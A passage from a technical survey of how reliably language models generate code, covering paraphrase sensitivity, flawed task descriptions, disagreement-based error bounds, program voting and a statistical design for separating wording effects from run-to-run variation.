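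Suppose a task has paraphrases at distances 1, 2, 4 and 7, and the program first changes behaviour at 4. The task's last success is at 2 and its first failure is at 4. If a second task has values of 5 and 6, averaging across the two tasks gives $R^{*}$ = 3.5 for the last success and $R^{o}$ = 5 for the first failure. Because the search stops early, it needs fewer than 20 requests per task. Paul and colleagues report that the method ranked their four models with confidence, though all four are now old.

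The method requires every paraphrase to describe the same task, but the examples in the paper don't meet this requirement. The software replaces words with others that occur in similar contexts but may differ in meaning. For example, it changes a request to replace "a specified character" into a request to replace "a specified protagonist". If a model then generates a different program, that program may be a correct response to the new wording.

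Run-to-run variation can also end the search too soon, because the search generates only one program per paraphrase. If resending an identical prompt changed the program's behaviour 5% of the time, a search through ten harmless paraphrases would stop by mistake about 40% of the time.

### Ambiguous, contradictory and incomplete descriptions

Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, changed the meaning of descriptions on purpose. They define three flaws:

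- An ambiguous description has more than one interpretation.
- A contradictory description contains statements that conflict.
- An incomplete description does not define what should happen for every possible input and situation.

For each HumanEval and MBPP task, GPT-4 wrote one version per flaw. Five reviewers rated 85% of these versions as natural and agreed that 93% had the intended flaw. The researchers corrected the rest by hand, then ran the generated programs on the original tests. The table gives the percentage of HumanEval tasks that the larger models solved.

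| Model | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.8 | 45.1 | 34.8 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.0 | 61.1 | 56.1 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 71.3 | 48.8 | 44.5 | 9.1 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 50.0 | 29.3 | 26.8 | 4.9 |

Larbi and colleagues summarise the losses as 20 to 40 percentage points, but these four models lost between 45 and 78 points when descriptions were contradictory. They mention greedy decoding but also say that GPT-4 ran in its default configuration, so its results may include random sampling. Most of the programs still ran without errors. For contradictory descriptions, 95% of GPT-4's programs ran, but 89% ran and failed the tests, so a user would often have had no warning of a problem.

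A program can follow the changed description exactly and still fail the test, so a failure here does not show that the model misread its instructions. One MBPP task asks whether two numbers differ in exactly one binary digit, and the incomplete version asks only whether they differ. For 1 and 2, the original answer is no, because 01 and 10 differ in two digits, but the right answer to the incomplete version is yes. The contradictory version of another task asks for the n smallest items but says to return only one, which no program can do unless n is 1.

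The pass rates therefore measure how often a model produces code that does what the task's first author wanted, even where the prompt doesn't specify it. That still matters to users, because someone who forgets to mention a requirement usually wants it met anyway.

### Which differences should change the program

A change in the program counts as a lack of robustness only if the program should have stayed the same. The meteorologist's description from the start of this section shows how to tell whether it should have.

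| Change to the description | What should happen to the program |
|---|---|
| "Average for each day" instead of "daily mean" | Same behaviour |
| Spanish instead of English | Same behaviour, though comments may change language |
| A polite question instead of a command | Same behaviour |
| 12 valid hours instead of 18 | Different behaviour |
| A request to show the results on a web page | Different behaviour and structure |
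| No mention of −999 | Several programs are faithful to the description |

Differences in style are harder to judge, because a beginner might want a simple loop where an engineer would want a class. A model that adapts its code to the apparent reader isn't necessarily unreliable, but the adaptation should not remove a feature that both readers need. For example, if a bike shop's program needs user accounts, it also needs password protection, whether a beginner or an engineer asked for it.

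In the last row of the table, a model could average the −999 values, drop them or stop with an error. If it always chose the same option, it would be consistent but could be wrong for this user every time. Asking "Does your file use a special number for missing readings?" would resolve the ambiguity and could bring the beginner, the meteorologist and the engineer to the same result. However, someone who wants a quick script won't answer ten questions. Questions are most useful when the faithful programs would give different results on data that the user actually has.

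A model must notice a flaw in a description before it can ask about it. Larbi and colleagues asked seven models to label 600 descriptions, a balanced mix of original and altered versions, as clear or unclear. They scored the labels with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. The scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.47. For most models, contradictions were the easiest flaw to identify and ambiguity was the hardest. When the researchers asked what was unclear, the models' explanations were almost always unclear or irrelevant.

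The models were from 2024 or earlier, and the labels are open to dispute. The descriptions labeled clear were the benchmarks' originals, but one from MBPP asks for the "similar elements" of two lists without defining "similar". A model that called it unclear would be marked wrong for a reasonable answer. The experiment also didn't let models ask a question and use the reply, so it can't show how much clarification would improve their programs.

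### Consequences for users, teams and benchmarks

People who ask for the same program can get code of very different quality. At the rates Afrin and colleagues measured, someone who described 100 Java tasks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Hindi would have got about 18 working programs, compared with 37 in English. An average over all users would not show this gap, and the Hindi speaker would have no English result to compare with.

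Colleagues can end up with incompatible programs. The meteorologist's program leaves out days with too few readings, while the engineer's returns a value for every day. Each program passes its author's tests, but if the engineer builds a monthly chart that needs a value for every date, the chart may crash when someone switches to the meteorologist's program. The team can avoid this by agreeing on the function's inputs, outputs and treatment of missing data before anyone writes a prompt.

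When a user reports a fault in a generated program, support staff who describe the task in their own words may get a program without the fault and conclude that the user made a mistake. Using the user's exact prompt helps, but hidden context and variation between runs can still change the result. Saving the original program lets staff investigate the fault without having to generate the program again.

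Benchmarks usually have one description per task, so their scores partly reflect how well a model responds to one author's phrasing. Changing the description can change which model scores highest. On the English versions of the Java tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 37.13%, followed by GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. On the Hindi versions, GPT-4o mini came first with 33.61% and Claude came last with 17.91%.

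## What agreement says about correctness

A disagreement between two programs for the same task can show that one of them is wrong, although repeatability and paraphrase robustness don't measure correctness. For example, problem 83 from HumanEval asks how many positive integers with n digits begin or end with 1. For n = 2 the answer is 18, counting the ten numbers from 10 to 19 and the eight numbers 21, 31 and so on up to 91. Two runs of this prompt can turn out in four ways.

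| Case | Example for n = 2 |
|---|---|
| Same and right | Both programs return 18 |
| Same and wrong | Both return 19 |
| Different and all right | One uses a loop and the other a formula, and both return 18 |
| Different and some wrong | One returns 18 and the other 19 |

If the tester compares text, it is common for programs to differ and all be correct. The six Rust programs from Claude Opus 4.6, for example, all passed their tests. If the tester compares outputs, correct programs can differ only when the task accepts several answers, such as a list in any order.

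These two programs are the same and wrong:

```python
def starts_one_ends(n):          # for n of 2 or more
    begin = 10 ** (n - 1)
    end = 9 * 10 ** (n - 2)
    return begin + end

def starts_one_ends(n):
    return 19 * 10 ** (n - 2)
```

Both programs count 11 twice because it begins and ends with 1. They compute the same function, so comparing their outputs would show no difference on any input.

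### How disagreement sets a minimum error rate

Suppose each input has exactly one correct output $y$, and two programs return $a$ and $b$ for it. If $a$ and $b$ differ, at most one of them can equal $y$, so at least one program is wrong. Disagreement therefore can't be more common than the two programs' errors added together:

$$P(a \neq b) \le P(a \neq y) + P(b \neq y)$$

Two runs of one prompt under the same settings have the same error rate $e$. If $d$ is the disagreement rate, then $d \le 2e$, or

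$$e \ge \frac{d}{2}$$

If two runs disagree on 30% of inputs, their average error rate is at least 15%. On 100 inputs, the two programs produce 200 outputs, and at least one output in each of the 30 disagreements must be wrong, so at least 30 of the 200 are wrong.

The lower limit on the error rate is slightly higher if the runs are independent, because both runs will then be wrong in some pairs. Two independent runs are both right at least $(1-e)^2$ of the time, and whenever both are right they agree. So $1 - d \ge (1-e)^2$, which means that if 30% of pairs disagree, the error rate is at least 16.3%.

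The first inequality also applies to two wordings of a task, whose error rates may differ. If their programs disagree on 30% of inputs, the two error rates add up to at least 30%, so at least one of them is 15% or higher. This holds only if both wordings specify the same behavior.

The task also has to cover the inputs being compared. Problem 83 doesn't define an answer for n = −3, so one program could raise an error for that input and another return 0 without either being wrong. Even when programs disagree on an input the task covers, the disagreement doesn't show which program is wrong.

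### Incoherence in 16 models

In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) define incoherence as the probability that two independently generated programs give different outputs on a random input. They prove that this probability is at most twice the error rate.

The study tested 16 models, the newest from mid-2025, on 426 MBPP tasks and the 164 HumanEval tasks. Each model wrote ten programs per task at a temperature of 0.6. A fuzzer generated 1,000 inputs per task by altering the benchmarks' test inputs, and a reference solution supplied the correct outputs.

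| Average over 16 models | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 30.1% | 10.5% |
| Incoherence | 12.0% | 5.6% |
| Detection rate | 69% | 66% |
| Error rate on tasks with no incoherence | 18.7% | 4.7% |

Among tasks with some wrong output, the detection rate is the share on which the programs disagreed at least once. The rate counts tasks, although the abstract describes it as about two-thirds of incorrect programs.

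An extended version of the paper from 2025 lists results for each model. On HumanEval, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had both the lowest error rates and the lowest detection rates.

| Model, HumanEval | Incoherence | Minimum error it implies | Measured error | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 9.8% | 21.4% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 4.8% | 2.4% | 9.3% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 6.3% | 30% |
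| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 6.1% | 28% |

Claude Sonnet 4's error rate was about 16 times the minimum that its incoherence implies. When it made a mistake, it usually made the same one every time.

Lower temperatures also make errors harder to detect. With GPT-4o on MBPP, the detection rate was 81% at a temperature of 1 but only 54% at 0.2. At temperature zero, a perfectly repeatable model would have no incoherence, and the inequality would imply only that its error rate is at least zero. Generating more programs helps detection more than testing more inputs. Increasing the number of programs per task from 2 to 50 raised GPT-4o's detection rate on MBPP from 40% to 81%, while increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 raised it only from 68% to 74%.

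Valentin and colleagues also ranked the models by how many tasks showed any incoherence, and compared this ranking with one based on how many showed any error. The rank correlations were 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval, and they conclude that incoherence can reliably replace an evaluation that uses correct answers. This conclusion is too strong. The correlation holds for these 16 models at one temperature, but a developer could improve a model's incoherence ranking by making it more repeatable, for instance by lowering its temperature, without fixing any errors.

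### Why agreement sets no maximum

The disagreement rate does not set a matching upper limit on the error rate. Two runs that always agree could both be right every time or wrong every time, since agreement depends only on how the outputs compare with each other. Runs that often disagree can also all be wrong. If 82% of runs return 19 for problem 83, the other 18% return 20, and neither answer is correct, two runs disagree about 30% of the time and the error rate is 100%.

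Agreement becomes evidence of correctness only with an assumption about how errors are distributed. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, state the condition exactly. Let $p$ be the probability of the correct answer and $\beta$ that of the most common wrong one, and define

$$L = \frac{1 - p}{\beta}$$

If the errors are split evenly among three wrong answers, $L$ is 3, and no wrong answer can have a share above one third. Any answer with a larger share must then be correct. In general, an answer is guaranteed to be correct if its share exceeds $1/L$. If every wrong run makes the same mistake, $L$ is 1, and even a unanimous answer can be wrong.

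Khanbayov and Kurban measured $L$ at temperature zero for three models that answered questions about charts showing the same data in different styles. Where the most common answer was wrong, the median $L$ was between 1.33 and 1.50, so an answer would typically have needed a share of at least 67% to 75% to count as proven. Code may behave differently from charts, but estimating $L$ for code also requires tasks with known answers. When Khanbayov and Kurban trained a model on its own most common answers, its accuracy fell in all five runs.

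For code, the most direct evidence comes from Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*. They sampled six programs per problem from the easy part of LiveCodeBench and looked at problems on which at least three of the six were wrong. At least five of the six programs shared the same wrong behaviour on 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. In one example, Qwen3-8B wrote three different programs to count how many items to take from the end of a list to collect every number from 1 to k, and all three miscounted in the same way.

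Mixing models makes this less likely. When Wei and colleagues took three programs from each model, the share fell to 6%. They measure the spread of behaviours with entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{s} p(s) \log_2 p(s)$$

where $p(s)$ is the share of programs with behaviour $s$, and each model's programs together count equally. Three programs with the same mistake have an entropy of zero, which looks like certainty. If a second model's programs all make a different mistake, each behaviour has a share of one half and the entropy rises to 1. Every program is still wrong, but now the disagreement gives a warning.

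Different models can also share a mistake, as *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) points out. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared programs from four models on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. On 147 of the 164 problems, all four programs behaved the same on the shared inputs, and 95.2% of these agreed solutions were correct. On the 17 problems where the models split, the most common behaviour was correct 52.9% of the time. Agreement was therefore a useful signal. But these percentages correspond to 7 failures among the unanimous problems and 8 among the split ones, so checking for disagreement would have missed nearly half of the failures.

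### Metamorphic prompt testing

Since repeated runs often share a mistake, a tester can reword the prompt to make different mistakes more likely. Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing*, use this to check a single program, called the target:

1. Ask the model to paraphrase the task description, leaving the function's name, arguments and worked examples unchanged.
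2. Generate one program from each paraphrase.
3. Use a fuzzer to create 20 inputs that exercise the target program.
4. Flag the target as wrong if more than half of the other programs differ from it on at least one input.

They tried the method on HumanEval with a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the results are dated. They do not report a temperature. GPT-4 wrote 24 wrong programs and 140 correct ones.

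| Comparison | Wrong programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Three paraphrases | 58.3% | 6.5% |
| Five paraphrases | 75.0% | 8.6% |
| Seven paraphrases | 75.0% | 11.4% |
| Same prompt, five times | 58.3% | 7.1% |
| Five paraphrases, flagging any difference | 83.3% | 22.1% |

With five paraphrases, the method flagged 30 programs, 18 of them wrong and 12 correct. Of the 134 programs it didn't flag, 128 (95.5%) were correct, compared with 85.4% of all 164. Paraphrasing caught four more wrong programs than repeating the original prompt, which is promising but a small difference to generalise from.

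The errors it missed included one on Problem 83. The paraphrases were nearly identical to the original (one replaced "total quantity" with "total amount"), and every program was wrong in the same way.

Problem 26 shows how false alarms arise. The original task is to remove all numbers that occur more than once, so `[1, 2, 2, 3]` should become `[1, 3]`. One paraphrase uses the words "eliminate any repeating integers", which many readers would take to mean `[1, 2, 3]`. Wang and Zhu attribute the false alarm to the paraphrases being too similar to one another. A simpler explanation is that the paraphrases changed the task, in which case the programs could differ even if each one followed its prompt correctly.

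### Choosing a program by its behaviour

Later systems use agreement to choose among several programs rather than to check a single one. They assume, as *UCoder* (2025) puts it, that "correctness is singular while incorrectness is diverse". If so, the correct programs will form the largest group with matching outputs. *CoSPlay* (2026) makes the same assumption. It first keeps the programs that pass the most model-written tests, then picks one from the largest group with matching outputs.

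*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DiffCodeGen, a system that chooses among generated programs without existing tests. It generates 18 programs, fuzzes one of them to collect inputs, and runs all 18 on those inputs. The distance between two programs is the share of inputs on which their results differ. The system clusters the programs into two groups by this distance and returns the most central program of the larger group.

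This raised the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved by 0.5 to 13.5 percentage points compared with a single program, depending on the model and how the candidates were generated. GPT-4o mini went from 40.9% to 54.4% with repeated sampling at a temperature of 0.7. A few candidates give most of the benefit. For GPT-4.1 nano, the rate was 47.4% with one program, 51.9% with four and 54.4% with 18.

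The system can also generate its candidates from 18 altered prompts, but in three repeated experiments on newer problems, this scored 0.9 to 1.6 points lower on average than resampling the original prompt. Some of the alterations may explain the difference, because they do more than reword the prompt. One adds efficiency requirements, and another adds text suggesting that the task has several interpretations.

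Whether voting helps depends on how a model's errors are distributed. Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of runs. If the other 60% scatter over many behaviours, the correct programs form the largest group, and with enough programs the vote will almost always pick it. But the vote will almost always be wrong if the other 60% share one mistake, and picking a single program at random would then work better. In *LLMs as a Jury*, the vote solved 90.9% of the problems, slightly fewer than the best of the four models solved alone (93.3%).

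*ExeCRE* (2026) tries to avoid this by estimating how error-prone each program is from the whole pattern of agreements, instead of counting votes on each input separately. In one example, a single input triggers two different kinds of bug, so four wrong programs give the same output and outvote the correct ones. Their disagreements on other inputs can still show that these programs are less reliable.

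### Stable success and stable failure

When tests are available, repeated runs can show how much of a model's success is dependable. Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, ran 16 models five times on each of 100 recent LeetCode problems, with two prompt templates. Let $N$ be the number of problems, $R$ the number of runs per problem, and $\hat{p}_i$ the share of runs that pass all tests on problem $i$. They calculate three measures:

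$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{p}_i$$

$$\text{perfect stability rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{p}_i = 1]$$

$$\text{average variance} = \frac{R}{R-1} \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(\hat{p}_i - \hat{p}_i^{\,2}\right)$$

The pass rate is the chance that a single run succeeds. The perfect stability rate is the share of problems on which every run succeeds. Average variance is zero if each problem's runs all pass or all fail, and highest if about half of each problem's runs pass.

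A model with a 90% chance of solving each problem on each run would have a perfect stability rate of about 59% over five runs, because $0.9^5$ is 0.59. A model that always solves 90 of 100 problems and never solves the other ten has the same pass rate but a perfect stability rate of 90%. The rate tends to fall as the number of runs rises, so a figure from five runs can't be compared with one from ten.

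Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen-Turbo show how differently models can fail. The table gives their results with the more detailed template. The reported variances fit the formula only without the factor $R/(R-1)$, so the factor is added back to calculate the disagreement in the fourth row.

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 53.8% | 34.4% |
| Perfect stability rate | 36.0% | 32.0% |
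| Average variance, as reported | 0.0704 | 0.0088 |
| Pairs of runs with different verdicts | 17.6% | 2.2% |
| Minimum error implied by that disagreement | 8.8% | 1.1% |
| Actual error rate | 46.2% | 65.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash solved more problems, but a third of its successes came from problems it failed on other runs. Qwen-Turbo's verdicts hardly ever changed. Its figures imply that it failed 63 or 64 of the 100 problems on all five runs and had mixed results on only four or five. Someone who looked only at the consistency of the verdicts would prefer Qwen-Turbo, although it was wrong about two-thirds of the time.

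Zhou and colleagues argue that pass rate and perfect stability rate can rank models differently. Their example compares GPT-4.1, with a perfect stability rate of 47.5%, to GPT-4.1 mini, with 50.0%. The 47.5% figure is impossible, because the rate is the percentage of 100 problems that a model solved on every run and so must be a whole number. Other models in the same table do support the argument. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slightly higher pass rate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (53.8% against 52.8%) but a lower perfect stability rate (36.0% against 43.0%).

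The two templates differed only in how detailed their general instructions were, and no model's perfect stability rate changed significantly between them. With 100 problems, though, the study had less than a 20% chance of detecting a difference of four percentage points. It also didn't reword the problems themselves, so it provides little evidence of how robust the models are to paraphrasing.

These results don't measure repeatability at temperature zero, because the runs used a temperature of 0.3, except for o4-mini, which doesn't accept a temperature setting. If a model returned exactly the same program on every run, its perfect stability rate would equal its pass rate and its average variance would be zero, however many problems it solved.

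## Designing a test that separates wording from run-to-run variation

A tester who runs each wording of a task only once cannot tell whether the wording changed the program. Suppose the tester writes two wordings for each of 100 tasks, and the two resulting programs behave differently for 50 of the tasks. A repeatable model could produce this result if half of the rewordings changed its program. So could a model that ignores the wording and picks one of two programs at random on every run. If the tester sends every prompt again, the repeatable model returns the same programs, while the random one changes about half of them.

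*Brittlebench* reports only an upper bound on how much of the variation in scores comes from prompts, because some of that variation could come from repeated runs. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that 10% to 34% of the variance in creative writing tasks arose within a single model, and warns that evaluators who run each prompt only once can mistake this variance for an effect of the prompt.

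### Measuring the wording effect

Within-prompt agreement, $W$, is the share of pairs of runs from the same prompt whose programs count as the same. Between-prompt agreement, $B$, is the same share for pairs of runs from two different wordings. The wording effect is $W - B$, or how much less often programs match when the wording changes too.

Suppose a tester runs each wording $R$ times, and wording $i$ produces behaviour $a$ in $n_{ia}$ of those runs. Then

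$$W_i = \frac{\sum_a n_{ia}(n_{ia}-1)}{R(R-1)}, \qquad B_{ij} = \frac{\sum_a n_{ia}\,n_{ja}}{R^2}$$

$W$ is the average of $W_i$ over the wordings, and $B$ is the average of $B_{ij}$ over all pairs of wordings. With one run per wording, $R - 1$ is zero, so $W_i$ is undefined.

In the following example, a task has three wordings with four runs each, and each letter stands for one behaviour.

| Comparison | Behaviours | Matching pairs |
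|---|---|---|
| Within wording 1 | x, x, x, y | 3 of 6 |
| Within wording 2 | x, x, x, x | 6 of 6 |
| Within wording 3 | z, z, z, x | 3 of 6 |
| Between 1 and 2 | | 12 of 16 |
| Between 1 and 3 | | 3 of 16 |
| Between 2 and 3 | | 4 of 16 |

$W$ is 12/18, or 2/3, and $B$ is 19/48, or about 0.40, so the wording effect is 13/48, or about 0.27. Programs from different wordings disagree about 60% of the time, but programs from the same wording already disagree 33% of the time, so the remaining 27 percentage points are due to the wording. To use a similarity score such as TSED, the tester averages the pairs' scores instead of counting matches.

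The test needs repeated runs of every wording, not just the original. Suppose the original returns x half the time and y half the time, while a reworded version always returns x. Two runs of the original match 50% of the time, and so do one run of each wording, so if only the original is repeated, the wording appears to have no effect. Repeating the reworded prompt shows that its runs match 100% of the time. The average within-prompt agreement, $W$, is then 0.75, and subtracting the 0.5 agreement between wordings gives a wording effect of 0.25.

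If $p_a$ and $q_a$ are the probabilities of behaviour $a$ under two wordings, then with enough runs the effect approaches

$$W - B = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a (p_a - q_a)^2$$

This is zero only if both wordings produce every behaviour equally often. With few runs, the estimate can fall below zero by chance.

### A precedent from outside code

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) used this kind of baseline in *JudgeSense* to study language models as judges that rate or label text. They gave each of 25 judges up to 880 items. Each judge saw every item four times, twice with one instruction and twice with a reworded one. All ran at temperature zero except Claude Opus 4.7, which doesn't accept that setting.

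On all four types of task, rewording lowered agreement by more than the judges' own inconsistency did. The average effect was 0.181 when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, but only 0.034 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. Part of the gap came from the number of possible answers. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the five ratings into "high" and "low", the coherence effect shrank by about 59%. The same problem affects comparisons of code, because programs can differ in text in many ways but can only pass or fail a test suite. A wording effect measured on text therefore can't be compared with one measured on test results.

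The study also shows how poor repeatability can hide a wording effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the same summaries through Anthropic's interface and through an agent harness, software that sent the items in batches and did not let the researchers set the temperature.

| Claude Haiku 4.5, coherence ratings | W | B | W − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.206 |
| Agent harness | 0.684 | 0.560 | 0.124 |

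In the harness, ratings agreed less across wordings ($B$), but agreement within a prompt ($W$) fell even further, so the measured wording effect, $W - B$, was smaller. Because $W - B$ can never exceed $W$, the measured effect can't be large for a model that rarely repeats itself. In the extreme case, Mistral Medium produced 50 different texts in 50 runs, so $W$ is zero when comparing exact text, and $W - B$ can't reveal any effect of wording.

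For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusions from results with a $W$ below 0.90. That threshold may be too strict for code. At temperature zero, for example, pairs of GPT-3.5's programs for CodeContests agreed on only 59% of tests. It seems more useful to report $W$ and $B$ alongside the effect, and to treat a small effect as inconclusive when $W$ is low.

| W | B | Interpretation |
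|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | Same program for every run and wording |
| 1.00 | 0.25 | Repeatable, but sensitive to wording |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | Runs vary, and rewording adds no measurable variation |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | Too little repeatability to measure a wording effect |

Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, compared the brands that AI assistants recommended to buyers. The overlap between two lists, as a share of all the brands in either, averaged 0.50 to 0.61 for repeated prompts and 0.288 for prompts with cosmetic rewording. However, the repeated runs used a separate set of 50 prompts, so part of the gap could come from differences between the two sets. To avoid this, $W$ and $B$ should come from the same tasks.

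In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked models to score videos of robots from 1 to 5. They made one request per wording in the main study, then repeated 300 of them ten times. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 across repeated requests and 0.52 across paraphrases, although the hosted models ran at nonzero temperatures. Repeating only a sample saves money and can show that run-to-run variation is small on average, but it can't isolate the effect of wording on each task.

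Among studies of coding agents, Weinberger and Hozez's comes close to the full design. In one experiment, they ran 25 versions of the prompt three times each on six tasks with three models, but they measured cost and reasoning rather than whether the programs matched. Telling the models to consider several approaches multiplied the amount of reasoning by 3.0 when the instruction was concise and by 6.7 when it was verbose. Control text of matching length left the amount of reasoning almost unchanged (0.96 to 1.05 times), so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

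To test whether a particular change matters, such as mentioning the user's profession, *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends comparing it with ordinary paraphrases that alter a similar share of the prompt's tokens. If mentioning the profession changes the program no more often than a paraphrase does, it probably has no special effect.

### The procedure

1. Choose tasks that resemble the intended use, including some that are new or private. Specify the function's name and arguments in every description, and fix the inputs for comparing programs before generating any.
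2. Write at least three wordings of each task and have people check that they ask for the same program. Add a few descriptions with a deliberately changed requirement, to check that the program changes when it should.
3. Fix the model version, system prompt, decoding settings and maximum output length. Turn off any cache that stores complete responses.
4. Send every wording of every task once, in random order. Repeat this whole round at different hours and on at least two days, with a new random order each time.
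5. Save each raw response, then extract the code with one rule. Label refusals, empty responses and cut-off programs separately.
6. Compare all pairs of programs for a task with the same rule.
7. Calculate $W$, $B$ and $W - B$ for each task before averaging over tasks.

Human checks matter in the second step because automatic ones miss errors. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a study of robots that follow written instructions, one of the researchers judged that 32% of the paraphrases changed the task, although a language model had approved them all. Comparing several models can also expose a faulty wording. In an earlier version of *JudgeSense*, one instruction accidentally reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no" and raised disagreement by nearly the same amount for every model. If a reworded coding task changes the program equally often for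 very different models, the wording may be wrong.

The fourth step keeps server conditions from looking like an effect of wording. Suppose a tester runs wording 1 four times at 9:00 and wording 2 four times at 15:00. Runs of the same wording then share similar traffic, which can raise $W$, while the two wordings run under different traffic, which can lower $B$. Both changes exaggerate the wording effect.

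Running in rounds removes this bias but can introduce a smaller one in the opposite direction. Two runs of the same wording always come from different rounds, but some pairs of runs from different wordings come from the same round and may match because they share server conditions. The tester can correct for this by leaving same-round pairs out of $B$. With four rounds, that leaves 12 of the 16 pairs for any two wordings.

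A coding test needs a separate rule for failed responses. Bellibatlu and colleagues count an unreadable answer as a disagreement, but exclude refusals and report how often refusals occur. The coding test can do the same, and should also report how often the model refuses one wording but not the other.

Results for individual tasks matter because very different patterns can produce the same average. An average wording effect of 0.10 could mean that every task has an effect of 0.10, or that one task in ten has an effect of 1 and the rest have none. Rewriting a few descriptions might solve the problem in the second case but not in the first.

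### How many runs to make

Five runs of a prompt are too few to reliably find rare outputs. If an output occurs in a fraction $r$ of runs, $n$ independent runs all miss it with probability $(1-r)^n$. For an output that occurs 5% of the time, five runs miss it with probability $0.95^5$, or 0.77. Seeing it at least once with 95% probability takes 59 runs.

The same formula shows how much a perfect match proves. If all $n$ runs return the same program, the 95% upper bound $u$ on the rate of other outputs satisfies $(1-u)^n = 0.05$, so

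$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works well for about 20 runs or more.

| Runs | Chance of missing an output with a 5% rate | Upper bound if all runs match |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 45% |
| 10 | 60% | 26% |
| 20 | 36% | 14% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 3% |
| 300 | Almost 0% | 1% |

These figures are valid only if the runs are independent and each output's probability stays constant. A cache that returns stored programs removes independence completely, and steady traffic can reduce it by keeping the order of addition the same. If 50 matching runs came from five periods, and the server's conditions stayed constant within each, the tester has about five independent observations, and the upper bound rises from 6% to 45%.

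Spreading the runs over several days makes them closer to independent. Adding a random comment to each prompt would also get around a cache, but the runs would then no longer test the same prompt. On a private server with batch-invariant kernels and fixed software and hardware, $W$ should be 1. Once the tester has confirmed this under varied traffic, one run per wording is enough.

Unlike pairwise agreement, the number of distinct programs grows with the number of runs. If program $a$ has probability $p_a$, the expected number of distinct programs in $n$ runs is

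$$\sum_a \left[1 - (1-p_a)^n\right]$$

Suppose a prompt produces one program 90% of the time and ten others 1% of the time each. On average, a tester would see about 1.5 distinct programs in 5 runs, 5 in 50 runs and 11 in 500 runs. The expected pairwise agreement is $0.9^2 + 10 \times 0.01^2$, or 0.811, however many runs the tester makes, although more runs make the estimate more precise.

### How many tasks to include

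For an average over tasks, extra tasks usually help more than extra runs. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, divides the variance of a score among its sources and uses a small pilot study to decide where to spend the budget. In a coding test with $N$ tasks, $V$ wordings of each and $R$ runs per wording, a simplified version of his formula for the variance of the average pass rate is

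$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NVR}$$

Extra runs reduce only the last term, while extra tasks reduce all three. For example, if the variances are 0.04 for tasks, 0.02 for wordings and 0.10 for runs, generating 1,200 programs from 50 tasks, with three wordings per task and eight runs per wording, gives a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. Generating the same number from 200 tasks, with three wordings per task and two runs per wording, reduces it to 1.8 points.

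In Messing's test on multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a design based on a pilot. He assumes that all the wordings measure the same thing, so they can't include a description that changes a requirement. His formula is also for a score, but a test of whether the code is the same still needs at least two runs per wording to calculate $W$. A reasonable compromise is to run every wording about four times and a small sample of prompts 59 times or more.

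A pilot also helps estimate the smallest effect the full test could detect. As a usual rule, a test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. If wording effects have a standard deviation of 0.25 across tasks, a test with 100 tasks has a standard error of 0.025 and can detect an average effect of about 0.07, while one with 400 tasks can detect about 0.035. In *JudgeSense*, 36 of the 87 results that met the repeatability threshold were too small for the test to detect reliably, even though most came from 250 items or more. Such results don't show that wording has no effect.

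### Why pairs of runs are not independent observations

The example with three wordings has 12 runs but 66 pairs, and each run belongs to 11 of them. If the single x under wording 3 had been another z, the results of ten pairs would change, raising $W$ from 0.67 to 0.83 and lowering $B$ from 0.40 to 0.25. The wording effect would rise from 0.27 to 0.58.

Treating pairs of runs as independent makes the estimate of $W$ look far more precise than it is. Suppose a prompt returns one program 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Fifty runs form 1,225 pairs, and treating them as independent gives a standard error of 0.011 for $W$. The correct standard error is about 0.068, six times as large.

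Resampling by task, a form of the bootstrap, avoids this mistake:

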